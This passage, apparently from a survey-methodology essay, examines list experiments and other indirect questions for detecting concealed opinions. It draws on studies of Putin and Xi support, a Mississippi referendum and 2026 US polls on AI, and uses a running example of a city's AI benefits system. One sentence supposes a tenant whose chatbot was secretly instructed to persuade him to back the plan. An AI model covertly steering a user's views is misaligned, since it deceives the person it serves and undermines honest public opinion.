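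People with strong opinions may also overreact to the sensitive item. Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024), in *A Scent of Strategy*, asked 1,965 Spaniards how many groups on a list they felt antipathy towards, and added "immigrants" to the list for some of them. Among left-wing respondents, those with the longer list gave lower numbers on average, which produced an estimate that minus 11% disliked immigrants. A direct question gave a figure of 5%. Rinken and colleagues suggest that some left-wing respondents lowered their whole count to make clear that they had not included immigrants. The negative estimate was statistically significant only at the 90% level, so it could be due to chance. If the suggestion is right, committed opponents of AI could distort a list experiment in the same way.

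People may report lower counts on longer lists even when the extra item is not sensitive. Researchers check for this *artificial deflation* with a *placebo list*, which adds an item that is not sensitive.

A common test for broken assumptions estimates the share of respondents of each possible type, such as people who support all four ordinary proposals but not the AI system. No share can be below zero, so a clearly negative estimate means something has gone wrong. Blair and colleagues ran this test on the 166 list experiments with enough data, and 160 passed. They warn that many failures may have gone unpublished, and a pass does not prove that the assumptions hold.

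### When people hide opposite views

So far, people who hide their opinions have mostly been on the same side of an issue, but it is risky to assume this will be true of AI. An engineer whose employer sells AI systems may hide her doubts, and an illustrator whose colleagues are boycotting AI may not admit that he likes it.

Suppose that 520 of 1,000 residents privately support the plan. Sixty claimants who oppose it say they support it, because they fear the benefits office. Sixty private supporters say they oppose it, because they live on the estate where neighbours are campaigning against the plan. These misreports cancel out, so the direct poll still finds 520 supporters. A perfect list experiment also puts support at 52%, and the council concludes that everyone is being frank, although 120 people have misreported their opinion.

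The estimate of support is correct here, but the estimate of concealment is wrong, because subtracting one total from the other shows only the net effect. Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, simulated this problem and found that misreporting in opposite directions pushes estimates of sensitivity bias towards zero. Some methods combine direct and list answers on the assumption that nobody falsely claims the sensitive view, and in the simulations these generally overestimated how common that view was. One diagnostic test wrongly indicated that the list experiments had failed, which might lead researchers to abandon a sound study.

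*Robustness against lying of the confidence interval for a fraction of population* (2026) considers lies in both directions under the crosswise model, and calls the two effects "gasconade", an old word for boasting, and "shame". In its simulations, the confidence interval kept its stated confidence level despite the lying. But the simulations gave the two effects equal importance, which gives errors the best chance of offsetting each other, so the result offers little reassurance about a poll in which one side has more to fear.

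Hatz and Randahl advise researchers to predict which groups will hide which view, and then analyse those groups separately. They also suggest wording the sensitive item so that at least one group has no reason to lie about it. In the city, the pollster could separate claimants from residents of the campaigning estate.

However, this requires many respondents. Suppose that claimants and their families make up half of every sample, so that the 60 false supporters are 12% of the 500 people in that half who answered the direct question. With 500 people from that half on each version of the list, the gap between the list experiment's estimate and the direct one would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The pollster could divide the city in exactly the right place and still not have clear evidence that anyone was lying. Comparing levels of support between groups is just as demanding. Blair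 and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, the true difference must exceed 20 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### A test against a real vote

Researchers can rarely check the answers to an indirect question against the truth, because they usually have no other way to learn it. A referendum allows this check, since the ballot is secret but the totals are public. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a "personhood" amendment to its constitution, which would have declared that life begins at conception. A poll taken the day before the vote found that 44% of likely voters planned to oppose the amendment, but almost 58% voted no.

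Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used the state's voter records to telephone people who had voted in the election in 19 counties where the "no" vote was unusually high given their votes for governor. The true "no" share in those counties was 65.3%. When interviewers asked 2,655 voters directly, only 30.5% said they had voted no, 45.4% said they had voted yes, and 19.4% refused to answer or said they didn't know.

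For the randomised response question, people tossed a coin in private and said "yes" if it landed on heads or if they had voted yes. Of those who answered, 68.5% said yes. Heads should account for 50 points of that, leaving 18.5 points from the half who got tails. This suggests that about 37% (18.5 out of 50) had voted yes and 63% no, within about two points of the official result.

The list experiment was less accurate. People given the ordinary list chose 1.54 items on average, and people given the longer list chose 2.11. The difference implies that 56% voted yes and 44% voted no, which understates the "no" vote by 21 points.

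Rosenfeld and colleagues also made an estimate for each county, with weights to correct for differences between the people they reached and all voters:

| Method | No answer given | Average error in the "no" share | Typical size of a county's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 19% | −23.6 points | 24.2 points |
| List experiment | about 2% | −14.9 points | 16.8 points |
| Endorsement experiment | under 1% | +6.9 points | 11.8 points |
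| Randomised response | 13% | +4.0 points | 7.5 points |

Only about one in twenty of the voters the researchers tried to reach took part, so the sample could have been unrepresentative. That is unlikely to explain most of the error in the direct question's results, because people from the same sample came close to the true result when a coin flip hid their individual answers.

But the coin method may have succeeded partly by luck. Interviewers first had people practise the coin toss on a question about whether they had voted, which all of them had. About 8% still answered "no". When the interviewers then asked how that toss had landed, 65% of those who replied said heads. When Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed that some people had said "heads" without tossing the coin, their estimate of the "no" vote fell to 54.9%. The list experiment also failed the test of its assumptions.

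The researchers expected direct questions to do badly in these counties, so the results show what indirect methods can recover when concealment is severe, but not that it is usually severe.

### What thirty years of list experiments found

To learn how common concealment is, Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017 and found 487. They could compare list and direct estimates in 264 where researchers had expected people to misreport in a particular direction. The table below includes the corrections from the errata. A positive number means that the share of people who claimed the view or behaviour when asked directly was higher than the list estimate.

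| Topic | Expected misreporting | Average difference, in points | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Too much | +14.2 | 7 to 21 | 21 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | Too little | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Vote buying | Too little | −8.4 | −13.3 to −3.7 | 19 |
| Voting in elections | Too much | +7 | −1 to 14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too little | +3.8 | −2.4 to 9.5 | 9 |
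| Religious prejudice | Too little | −1 | −7 to 4 | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Too little | −1.0 | −8 to 6 | 16 |
| Tolerance about sexual orientation | Too much | −1.8 | −19 to 14 | 5 |
| All topics | Too much | +12 | 8 to 15 | 68 |
| All topics | Too little | −3.5 | −5 to −2 | 196 |

People overstated their support most where a government might punish them for withholding it. Even there, the bias varied greatly between surveys. Blair and colleagues estimate that about half of surveys on support for authoritarian regimes have a true bias between 4.5 and 23.9 points.

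None of these topics is AI, so a pollster has to draw analogies based on whom respondents might fear. A claimant who depends on the benefits office is somewhat like a citizen who fears the state, though the stakes are lower. A homeowner who worries about seeming old-fashioned is more like the respondents in the prejudice studies, where the average difference was small.

The small averages measure sensitivity bias only if the list experiments were accurate, so they don't prove that people answered honestly. In Mississippi, the list experiment removed less than half of the error in the direct question. Blair and colleagues say the prejudice results could mean either that people reported their views honestly or that the lists didn't give them enough privacy. They conclude that, for most topics, the evidence can rule out average biases as large as 10 or 15 points, but not smaller ones that would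 still matter. For example, a bias of 8 points would have turned the city's 54% into 62%.

Many of the 264 experiments were also too small. In 98 of them, a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth. Only 59 were large enough both to improve on a direct question and to reliably show that a bias existed.

### Hidden opinions and hidden influence

Indirect questions can sometimes reveal that people are hiding what influenced them. After Kenya's 2007 election, the political scientist Eric Kramon asked voters about money from politicians. Blair and colleagues report that 23% said directly that they had received some, and a list experiment gave a similar estimate of 20%. But only 8% said directly that money had decided their vote, compared with the list estimate of 24%. People were willing to admit receiving money, but many apparently hid its effect on their vote.

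Those voters knew why they had voted as they did, but the tenant with the secretly instructed chatbot does not know why he supports the plan. He will therefore say yes to the card that reads "I support the plan" and include the AI system in his count. Even a perfect list experiment would count everyone the chatbot had persuaded as a private supporter, and the direct poll would give the same result.

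## What list experiments found in Russia, China and democracies

Russia and China are obvious places to look for preference falsification because both governments punish some of their critics and polls in both countries report very high support for them. If fear makes people overstate their support, a list experiment should give a lower figure than a direct question. It usually does, but list experiments on subjects people had little reason to lie about have sometimes produced gaps just as large.

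### Support for Putin in 2015

In *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues tested whether Russians were lying to pollsters about President Vladimir Putin. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, interviewed about 1,600 people face to face in January 2015 and a similar number in March. One group saw the names of three leaders of opposition parties that the state tolerated. The other saw the same names plus Putin's. Respondents in both groups said how many of them they supported.

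In January, people with the short list supported 1.11 politicians on average, and people with the long list supported 1.92. The difference puts Putin's support at 81% (95% confidence interval 70% to 91%). When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they supported him. A second pair of lists, with the past leaders Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin as the ordinary items, gave 79%. In March the direct figure was 88%, and the two list estimates were 80% and 79%.

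All four list estimates were below the direct answers, but only by 5 to 9 points, and Frye and colleagues concluded that Putin's ratings largely reflected what Russians thought. Either a little concealment or a fault in the method could explain the gaps.

### Artificial deflation and the Castro list

To find out which it was, the researchers also ran a placebo list in March 2015. Its ordinary items were Nelson Mandela and the leaders of Belarus and Germany, and the extra item was Fidel Castro. Russians had no obvious reason to hide their opinion of Castro. When asked directly, 60% said they supported him, but the list estimate was nine points lower. This suggests that the similar gap for Putin had little to do with fear.

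The cause may be artificial deflation, the undercounting that gets worse as a list gets longer. In the city's list experiment, the average was 1.90 for the short list and 2.42 for the long one, which implies 52% support for the AI system, compared with 62% in the direct poll. If nobody lied in the direct poll and true support is 62%, the group with the long list should have averaged 2.52. But if one person in ten in that group lost track and counted one proposal too few, the average would fall to 2.42. The pollster would then wrongly report that a tenth of the city was hiding its opposition.

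The Castro result was weak evidence on its own. The 95% interval for the nine-point gap ran from 19 points below the direct answer to 2 points above it, according to a memo the same researchers wrote for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. The gap could therefore have been due to chance, though later surveys made that much less likely.

### Russia from 2020 to 2022

By 2020 Putin's direct rating had fallen by more than 20 points, and the risks of opposing him had become more visible. Russian security services poisoned the opposition activist Alexei Navalny in August 2020, and the authorities arrested him when he returned to Russia in January 2021. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated their experiments during this period in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?* (2023), again with about 1,600 face-to-face interviews per survey. They added placebo lists for Castro,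 for the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and for Pavel Grudinin, an entrepreneur who had run for president as the Communist candidate.

| Survey | Person | Direct question | List estimates, with 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Putin | 63% | 54% (44–64) and 50% (41–58) |
| February 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% (31–49) |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% (30–50) and 44% (36–53) |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% (25–44) |
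| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46% (36–56) and 48% (38–57) |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% (30–47) |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% (10–26) |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% (54–72) |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% (32–49) |

The direct figures have margins of error of two or three points. Taken at face value, the lists suggest that Putin was roughly 10 to 20 points less popular than the polls reported, and that he no longer had majority support in 2021. But the lists also imply that more than a fifth of Russians falsely claimed to admire Castro, who died in 2016, and that as many did so for Brezhnev, who died in 1982.

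The Navalny results make it even harder to take the list estimates at face value. Supporting him was risky in early 2021, so a list experiment should have uncovered hidden supporters. Direct questions put his support at 20% in February and 22% in March, and three list estimates were 21%, 15% and 23%. If the lists were accurate, Russians lied about Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin but told the truth about Navalny. Frye and colleagues think it more likely that the lists underestimated support for everyone. In that case, Putin was about as popular as the polls reported, and Navalny was more popular than they reported, because his list estimates roughly matched the direct ones even though the lists missed some of his supporters.

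The results fit this explanation better if deflation removes a share of a person's supporters rather than a fixed number of points. In June 2022 the list estimate was about a quarter below the direct estimate for both Putin and Castro. The gap was 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro, but the extra 7 points need not reflect fear if deflation is proportional. In 2021 the list estimates were 36% to 40% below the direct estimates for the three placebo figures, and 30% to 37% below for Putin.

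These results do not rule out that some respondents were hiding opposition to Putin. Each gap in June 2022 has a margin of error of about nine points, so the difference between them has a margin of about 12 points. The data are compatible with a concealment rate of 15%. Frye and colleagues also acknowledge that deflation might vary between politicians in some unknown way, in which case their lists could not measure anyone's popularity.

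The researchers don't know why deflation was so much worse than in 2015. Interviewers had switched from paper to tablets, and Levada had taken over the random assignment of lists, though checks found nothing wrong with the assignment. In June 2022 the researchers also tried lists of statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", and the gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, so using politicians' names as the ordinary items did not cause the deflation. Careless counting is also an unlikely cause, because people who choose a number at random pull an estimate towards 50%. Grudinin's estimate moved away from 50%, and Castro's fell far below it on the list of statements.

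Deflation may not distort comparisons over time. Between June 2021 and June 2022, a period that included Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's direct rating rose from 69% to 84% and the estimate from the list of past leaders rose from 48% to 63%, an increase of 15 points in each. If deflation lowered both list estimates by about the same amount, the wartime rise in his support was real, whatever the true level of that support.

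Frye and colleagues now recommend a placebo list for every experiment of this kind. They write that without theirs, they might have made "very strong – and potentially very wrong – claims" about how many Russians were lying.

### Russian support for the war in Ukraine

Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Solid support or secret dissent?*, surveyed 3,000 Russians online during the invasion of Ukraine. When asked directly, 71% said they supported the war, while the list estimate was 61%. Assuming a typical spread of answers, a list experiment of this size has a margin of error of about 7 points, so private support could plausibly have been between the mid-fifties and the high sixties.

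Before the article, Chapkovski and Schaub ran an experiment with a separate sample of 3,000 on 4 April 2022. They used Toloka, a Russian platform that pays people for small online tasks. The list's ordinary items were monthly payments to poor families, legal same-sex marriage, and state measures to prevent abortion. Half the respondents also saw "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". Support was 68% when measured by the direct question and 53% when measured by the list. Toloka's workers are younger, better educated and more urban than Russians in general. Weighting the sample to correct for age, sex and education raised the figures to 71% and 61%, but the researchers doubted that weights could make online workers representative.

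Artificial deflation could explain a gap of 10 or 15 points, and the write-up of the April experiment mentions no placebo list that would rule it out. Using ordinary items doesn't offer much protection either, given what happened when Frye and colleagues replaced names with statements. However, the Russian placebo results all come from face-to-face interviews. Frye and colleagues mention an online list experiment by Buckley and colleagues in which the error instead inflated Putin's support. If the same thing happened in the April experiment, more people were hiding their opposition to the war than the researchers estimated.

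Differences between groups provide some evidence of real concealment. In the April experiment, support for the war among people who said they were willing to take risks was about the same by either method. Among cautious people, 66% supported the war when asked directly, but the list estimate was 46%. If the gap came only from people miscounting the longer list, both groups should have shown it. The comparison is noisy because each group contained only about 1,500 people. Cautious people may also count differently from others.

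In the later experiment, 87% of people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war when asked directly, but the list estimate of their support was no higher than that of other respondents. Chapkovski and Schaub think some of these viewers were conforming to what seemed the proper opinion. Russian television, which carries the state's view of the war, may have taught viewers what to say without changing what they thought. If it had changed their private opinions, the list estimate would have been higher for them too.

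### Trust in the Chinese government

Surveys in China regularly find that about nine in ten people trust or support the central government. Official propaganda often cites one by Harvard University's Ash Center. Researchers who have checked these figures with list experiments disagree widely about how many people are hiding their real opinion.

The political scientist Wenfang Tang put a list experiment into the Chinese part of the 2012–13 World Values Survey, which interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face. When asked directly, 92% of respondents said they trusted the central government, while the list estimate was 88%. In *The “Surprise” of Authoritarian Resilience in China*, published in American Affairs, Tang writes that 8% to 10% of respondents hid their unhappiness with the central government. Even after allowing for that, support would be among the highest in the world.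 Some later researchers describe the experiment as having found no concealment.

In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) reached a very different result from a web survey with four list experiments on support for the regime. Direct answers were 16 to 22 points more favourable than the list estimates.

For *Making the List* (2022), Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people online between April and June 2018. When asked directly, 90.4% said they trusted China's central government, but the list estimate was 76.7%. They also asked about the removal of China's presidential term limit that March. Among people who took a side, 59.6% said they supported the removal, but the list estimate was 37%. The interval around that estimate extends above 50%, so the survey doesn't establish that most people opposed the change.

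The largest gaps come from online surveys that a market research firm ran in China in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people and quotas to match the 2010 census. About 95% said they supported President Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, while the list estimates were between 65% and 70%. Between 85% and 89% said China's system of government was the best they could think of, but the list estimates were just over 50%.

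| Study | Sample | Question | Direct | List | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | National, face to face | Trust in central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | Online | Four measures of support | – | – | 16–22 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | 1,602 online | Trust in central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | 1,602 online | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
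| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | 1,602 online, neutral answers excluded | Removal of the term limit | 59.6% | 37% | 22.6 |
| 2020 surveys | About 2,000 online, twice | Support for Xi | About 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 |

### Why the Chinese results differ

The studies may disagree partly because people had more to fear by 2018 or 2020 than when Tang's interviews took place, around the time Xi came to power. But the studies also differ in method. All the large gaps come from online surveys, whose respondents tend to be younger, richer and better educated than the population. The 2020 surveys used quotas to correct for this and still produced the largest gap.

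The presence of an interviewer may also affect answers. Interviewers in China have reported that some people count list items on their fingers, which reveals the items they chose. Someone who worries about this might give the safe answer to both the list and the direct question, and the two figures would then agree because both were wrong. Online respondents have no interviewer, but they may suspect that the state is monitoring their connection, and nobody can see whether they are paying attention.

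The ordinary items can weaken the protection too. Later researchers criticised Tang's survey for using statements that an official could check, such as attending a sports match every week. An official who knew the true answer to every ordinary item could work out the sensitive answer from the total. The 2020 surveys used vaguer statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan". But their list about China's system of government also included less innocuous items on private business and religious norms, so respondents may have seen several political questions where the researchers intended one.

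Many respondents in the 2020 surveys may well have answered carelessly. The researchers asked directly about three harmless subjects, such as whether people enjoyed hiking, and then asked about them again in a list. About half the respondents gave a total that didn't match their earlier answers. If half the sample had chosen numbers at random, true support of 94% for Xi would have appeared as 72%, not far above the actual estimates. But the same amount of carelessness would have reduced apparent support for the system of government only to about 68%, and excluding the inconsistent respondents barely changed the results. Random answers therefore probably don't explain the whole gap.

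The surveys also asked whether fear kept people from protesting. Of the people who said directly that they wouldn't protest, 8% gave fear of the consequences as their reason, which is about 5% of the whole sample. In the list experiment, nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that fear would keep them from protesting. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the direct question made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, and many may feel both. But artificial deflation can't explain the gap, because it lowers list estimates and so would have made the gap smaller.

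The researchers who ran the 2020 surveys called their list estimates an upper bound on support, reasoning that some people would be too frightened to answer even a list truthfully. The estimates are an upper bound only if the list format itself didn't lower them. The researchers reported no placebo list, so true support could be higher or lower than the estimates.

Nicholson and Huang's survey contains a partial substitute for a placebo. Central and local government were both compared with the same short list, and their long lists had the same number of items, so deflation should have affected both about equally. If deflation explains the whole 5.3-point gap for local government, it could explain roughly that much of the 13.7-point gap for central government. The remaining 8 points would then be due to greater caution about the more powerful body. Fear would produce a difference in this direction,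 but with about 500 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Studies also disagree about who conceals their views. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) compared four earlier studies and found conflicting results on how age and Communist Party membership relate to concealment. Richer, better educated and urban people were more likely to answer falsely, while people of lower social status were more likely not to answer, perhaps because they didn't understand the question.

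Direct questions can mislead anyone who wants to know why people support a government. Li and colleagues used two national face-to-face surveys about trust in local officials, one from 2014 that asked directly and one from 2015 that used a list experiment. In the direct answers, the expansion of social welfare was associated with greater trust. In the list data, the relationship disappeared or even reversed. A council could make a similar mistake if it found that claimants whom the AI system had paid promptly expressed the most support, and concluded that prompt payment increased support. People who have just received a payment may be especially careful about what they say.

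### Finding likely falsifiers from their answer patterns

List experiments need a specially designed survey, which may be too expensive or too dangerous to run. *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism* (Baik and Shen, 2025) proposes looking for signs of concealment in existing surveys. Its method, *latent profile analysis*, sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. Sincere supporters and candid opponents should each express the same view of the government throughout the survey. Someone hiding opposition might praise the government in response to blunt questions and criticise it in response to indirect ones.

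The analysis treats the sample as a mixture of hidden groups. If y is one person's set of answers, then

f(y) = p₁f₁(y) + p₂f₂(y) + … + p_K f_K(y),

where K is the number of groups, p₁ is the share of people in the first group, and f₁ describes how that group's answers spread around its own averages. A computer estimates the shares and averages that best fit the data. Researchers choose K by comparing how well models with different numbers of groups fit, with a penalty for complexity, and then decide for themselves what each group represents.

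Baik and Shen first tried this on 1,000 simulated respondents, 301 of whom they had programmed to falsify their answers to two sensitive questions out of six. The analysis found a group of 308 with that pattern and classified 96% of all respondents correctly. Real people's answers rarely follow such clear patterns. Even in the simulation, the model assigned a probability above 99% to its classification of 37 of the 45 respondents it misclassified, so these probabilities would not have helped researchers find most of the errors.

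In 2006, the authorities dismissed Shanghai's Communist Party chief, Chen Liangyu, for corruption while a national survey was under way, which let researchers compare answers from before and after. Many observers saw the dismissal as a political purge. Among Shanghai respondents who answered the question, 67% agreed before the dismissal that it is always correct to follow the government, and 83% agreed afterwards. A rise that large would almost never occur by chance. Answers to an unrelated question about business hardly changed.

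Among the 119 people interviewed before the dismissal, the analysis found 63% consistent supporters and 37% non-supporters. Among the 281 interviewed afterwards, it found 65% consistent supporters, 6% consistent non-supporters, and a new group of 29%. People in this new group mostly agreed with following the government, or declined to answer, but were critical on other questions, such as whether courts should obey it. Together with the consistent non-supporters, they make up 35%, close to the original 37%, as one would expect if most opponents had started to hide their views on the bluntest question.

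The pattern has other possible explanations. A resident who saw a corrupt official removed might sincerely think better of the government and still want independent courts. Baik and Shen warn that inconsistent answers don't prove dishonesty, and that a person who lies on every question will look like a true supporter. They advise against using the method to label individuals. In the city, it might pick out claimants who support the AI plan but say a computer should never refuse a claim. Some would fear the benefits office, and others would want the system to approve claims and leave refusals to officials.

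### Questions about democracy in Europe

In democracies, the usual worry is that people give the respectable answer in surveys to avoid embarrassment. Political scientists have long suspected that Europeans praise democracy for this reason. Magalhães and Aarslew (2025) tested this in three ways in *Survey measures of democratic attitudes and social desirability bias*.

They first used the European Social Survey, in which the COVID-19 pandemic forced six of 24 countries to switch from face-to-face interviews to questionnaires that people filled in alone. If respondents had been exaggerating their enthusiasm for democracy to please the interviewer, the enthusiasm they reported should have dropped in those six countries compared with the other 18. Across 93,210 respondents in the 2012 and 2020 rounds, it mostly didn't. The one sizeable fall, 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 10, was in the importance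 people gave to protecting minority rights, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing eight questions at once. Answers about immigration did change as expected, which suggests the comparison could detect concealment where it existed.

In Britain and Finland, both kinds of survey were run at the same time, with 3,740 and 2,920 respondents. People who answered alone were less willing to accept a strong leader who is above the law, by 0.27 points in Britain and 1.03 in Finland. If people had been hiding authoritarian views from interviewers, those who answered alone should have been more willing. In Britain, those who answered alone also rated democratic principles slightly lower, by between 0.19 and 0.57 points, which on its own could look like frankness. Magalhães and Aarslew suggest that people answering alone are less inclined to agree with whatever a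 questionnaire asks about.

In Portugal, 379 people answered a double list experiment on whether the government should be able to ignore court rulings that seem politically biased. The list estimate of support was 3.3 points below the direct one, so the experiment showed no sign of hidden support. However, its standard error was 6.1 points, so it could easily have missed hidden support of 5 points. Magalhães and Aarslew also cite a list experiment by Kaftan in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, which found no significant evidence that people hid the opinion that their country would be better off without democracy.

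### What high support under pressure proves

When a government can punish its critics, pollsters have reason to check a high approval figure, but the figure may still be accurate. In January 2015, 86% of Russians said they supported Putin, and the list estimate was 81%. In 2020, about 95% of Chinese respondents said they supported Xi, and the list estimates were nearly 30 points lower. The direct figures were little help in predicting how different these gaps would be. Across experiments on support for authoritarian regimes, the average gap is 14 points, but part of it may be artificial, because the list format itself lowers the estimate and so produces a gap in the same direction as fear would.

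Even sincere support is not necessarily consent. If most Russians privately backed Putin in 2015, their support would still count for less under Bernard Williams's critical theory principle, to the extent that the state's coercive power had produced it.

Concealment is easier to establish when fear and deflation would push an estimate in opposite directions, as they did in the Chinese question about protest. The city's pollster could therefore run a second list experiment with the item "I oppose letting an AI system decide housing-benefit claims". The direct poll found 62% in favour and 38% against. If a tenth of residents are hiding their opposition, the two experiments should give about 52% in favour and 48% against, a total of 100%. If miscounting instead lowers each estimate by 10 points, the results would be 52% in favour and 28% against, a total of 80%. With 1,000 people on each of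 the four lists, the total would have a margin of error of about 12 points, which is usually small enough to tell the two cases apart. The pollster would still need a separate test of attention to detect people who count at random.

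## Surveys of support for AI and digital surveillance

In polls taken during 2026, between 63% and 71% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. The pollsters asked directly, and few respondents had reason to fear punishment for their answers. Question wording is a more obvious source of error in these polls than fear.

### How wording changes the answers

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports the lowest of these figures, and an Economist/YouGov poll covered in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) found the highest. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and got 64%, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

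Pew and AP-NORC both found that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but their results differ for the other respondents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% of AP-NORC's respondents thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. In Pew's February survey, those figures were 19% and 2%, and 16% said they were not sure. Opinion may have shifted in the seven months between the polls. Some people with no view probably also say "about right" when a poll gives them no easy way to say they don't know. An AI company that cited the 27% as satisfied with the pace would probably be counting some of those people.

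Poll results differ more when the question is about stopping AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. In the same month, according to Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of voters polled by Data for Progress agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI until there were guardrails and to ban superintelligence. Someone who would rather slow AI down may still accept a pause if the only alternative on offer is to carry on. Campaigners could therefore use the two polls to support opposite claims about whether most people want AI development to stop.

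The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for regulating AI, asked a single sample of 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies for a data centre in their area (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). When the alternative to a ban was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, 38% chose the same ban, worded identically. The city's council could similarly influence support for its plan by choosing what to compare it with. More residents would probably accept the AI system if the alternative were long delays than if it were twenty more officials.

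Wording sometimes matters less than this. The AI Policy Institute found majority support on each of eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, ranging from 59% to 78%. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked three groups about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it gave the case for a pause, and 60% when it gave both sides. In these examples, adding an argument to the question made less difference than changing the alternative.

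*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, criticises a Blue Rose Research survey as a Democratic Party messaging exercise. One question asked people to choose between helping American workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they profited "while eliminating jobs". A person who thinks incentives would create jobs has no answer to pick. ITIF, which generally favours rapid adoption of new technology, also complains that the survey's report led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and buried a nearly even split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

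That even split isn't a neutral baseline either. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years and offered "equal" as a middle answer. Of the respondents, 18% expected a positive impact, 39% expected a negative one, and 35% chose "equal".

The same survey results can produce different headlines, depending on how the writer groups the answers. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) asked how important it was, if at all, for the US to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". The answers were 22% extremely important, 21% very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. A headline could accurately say that fewer than half of Americans think AI leadership is very important, or that three-quarters think it is important.

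### What people have in mind when they answer

Second Raven, a small research firm, tried to find out why two 2025 polls on AI had disagreed. In an Ipsos survey, 42% of Americans said AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 41% said the reverse, while in a Pew survey 50% were more concerned than excited and only 10% were more excited than concerned. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the firm asked 500 adults the Ipsos question in October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of when they answered.

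Half of respondents agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 20% disagreed. Most had judged AI by its effect on their own lives, and of these 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. The other 36% had considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, and only 31% of them agreed while 39% disagreed. Second Raven concludes that what people think about when they hear "AI" determines their answer. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already dislike AI may mention problems for society when an interviewer asks them to explain their answer. The firm also has an interest in the result, since it presents interviews of this kind as the remedy.

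Individuals' views of AI also vary over time. Annenberg asked whether people would oppose or support "the construction of new data centers in your area". Opposition rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July, and support fell from 21% to 14%. Both surveys used the same wording and mostly the same respondents. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 16), so a change in who took part can't explain the shift. Data centres had become an issue in the midterm campaigns, but the survey does not show whether people were responding to good arguments, party leaders or their electricity bills.

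Individual answers changed far more than this average. The correlation between a person's two answers on data centres was 0.55, where 1 would mean perfect stability. Philip Converse might have taken this as evidence that many people had no opinion to report. But the correlation for how often people used AI was only 0.66, even though that question asks about behaviour, not opinion. Some people's use will have changed in four months. Others may have been unsure whether to call their use "a few times" or "many times". Christopher Achen blamed this kind of vagueness for much of the instability Converse had found.

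Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* reports that 65% of respondents told Quinnipiac in March that they opposed an AI data centre in their community. Annenberg's February figure of 49% is also lower than this, but Annenberg let people answer "neither", and 30% did. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed. Offering "neither" could therefore account for the whole difference, although Quinnipiac's question also specified an *AI* data centre.

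A steady overall figure may hide large shifts within groups. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46% in August 2026, almost unchanged since late 2024. Over the same period, it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. One explanation is that partisans based their view of AI on their attitude to the government, which had changed from Democratic to Republican. If so, many of these answers were sincere but had little to do with the technology.

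### Opinions about AI in benefit and insurance decisions

Answers to general questions about AI are a poor guide to opinion on a system like the city's. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found them generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks. However, they largely did not want it to work without human oversight. The most acceptable use was translating for patients, and the least acceptable was deciding health insurance claims. The city's plan is much more like deciding claims than translating.

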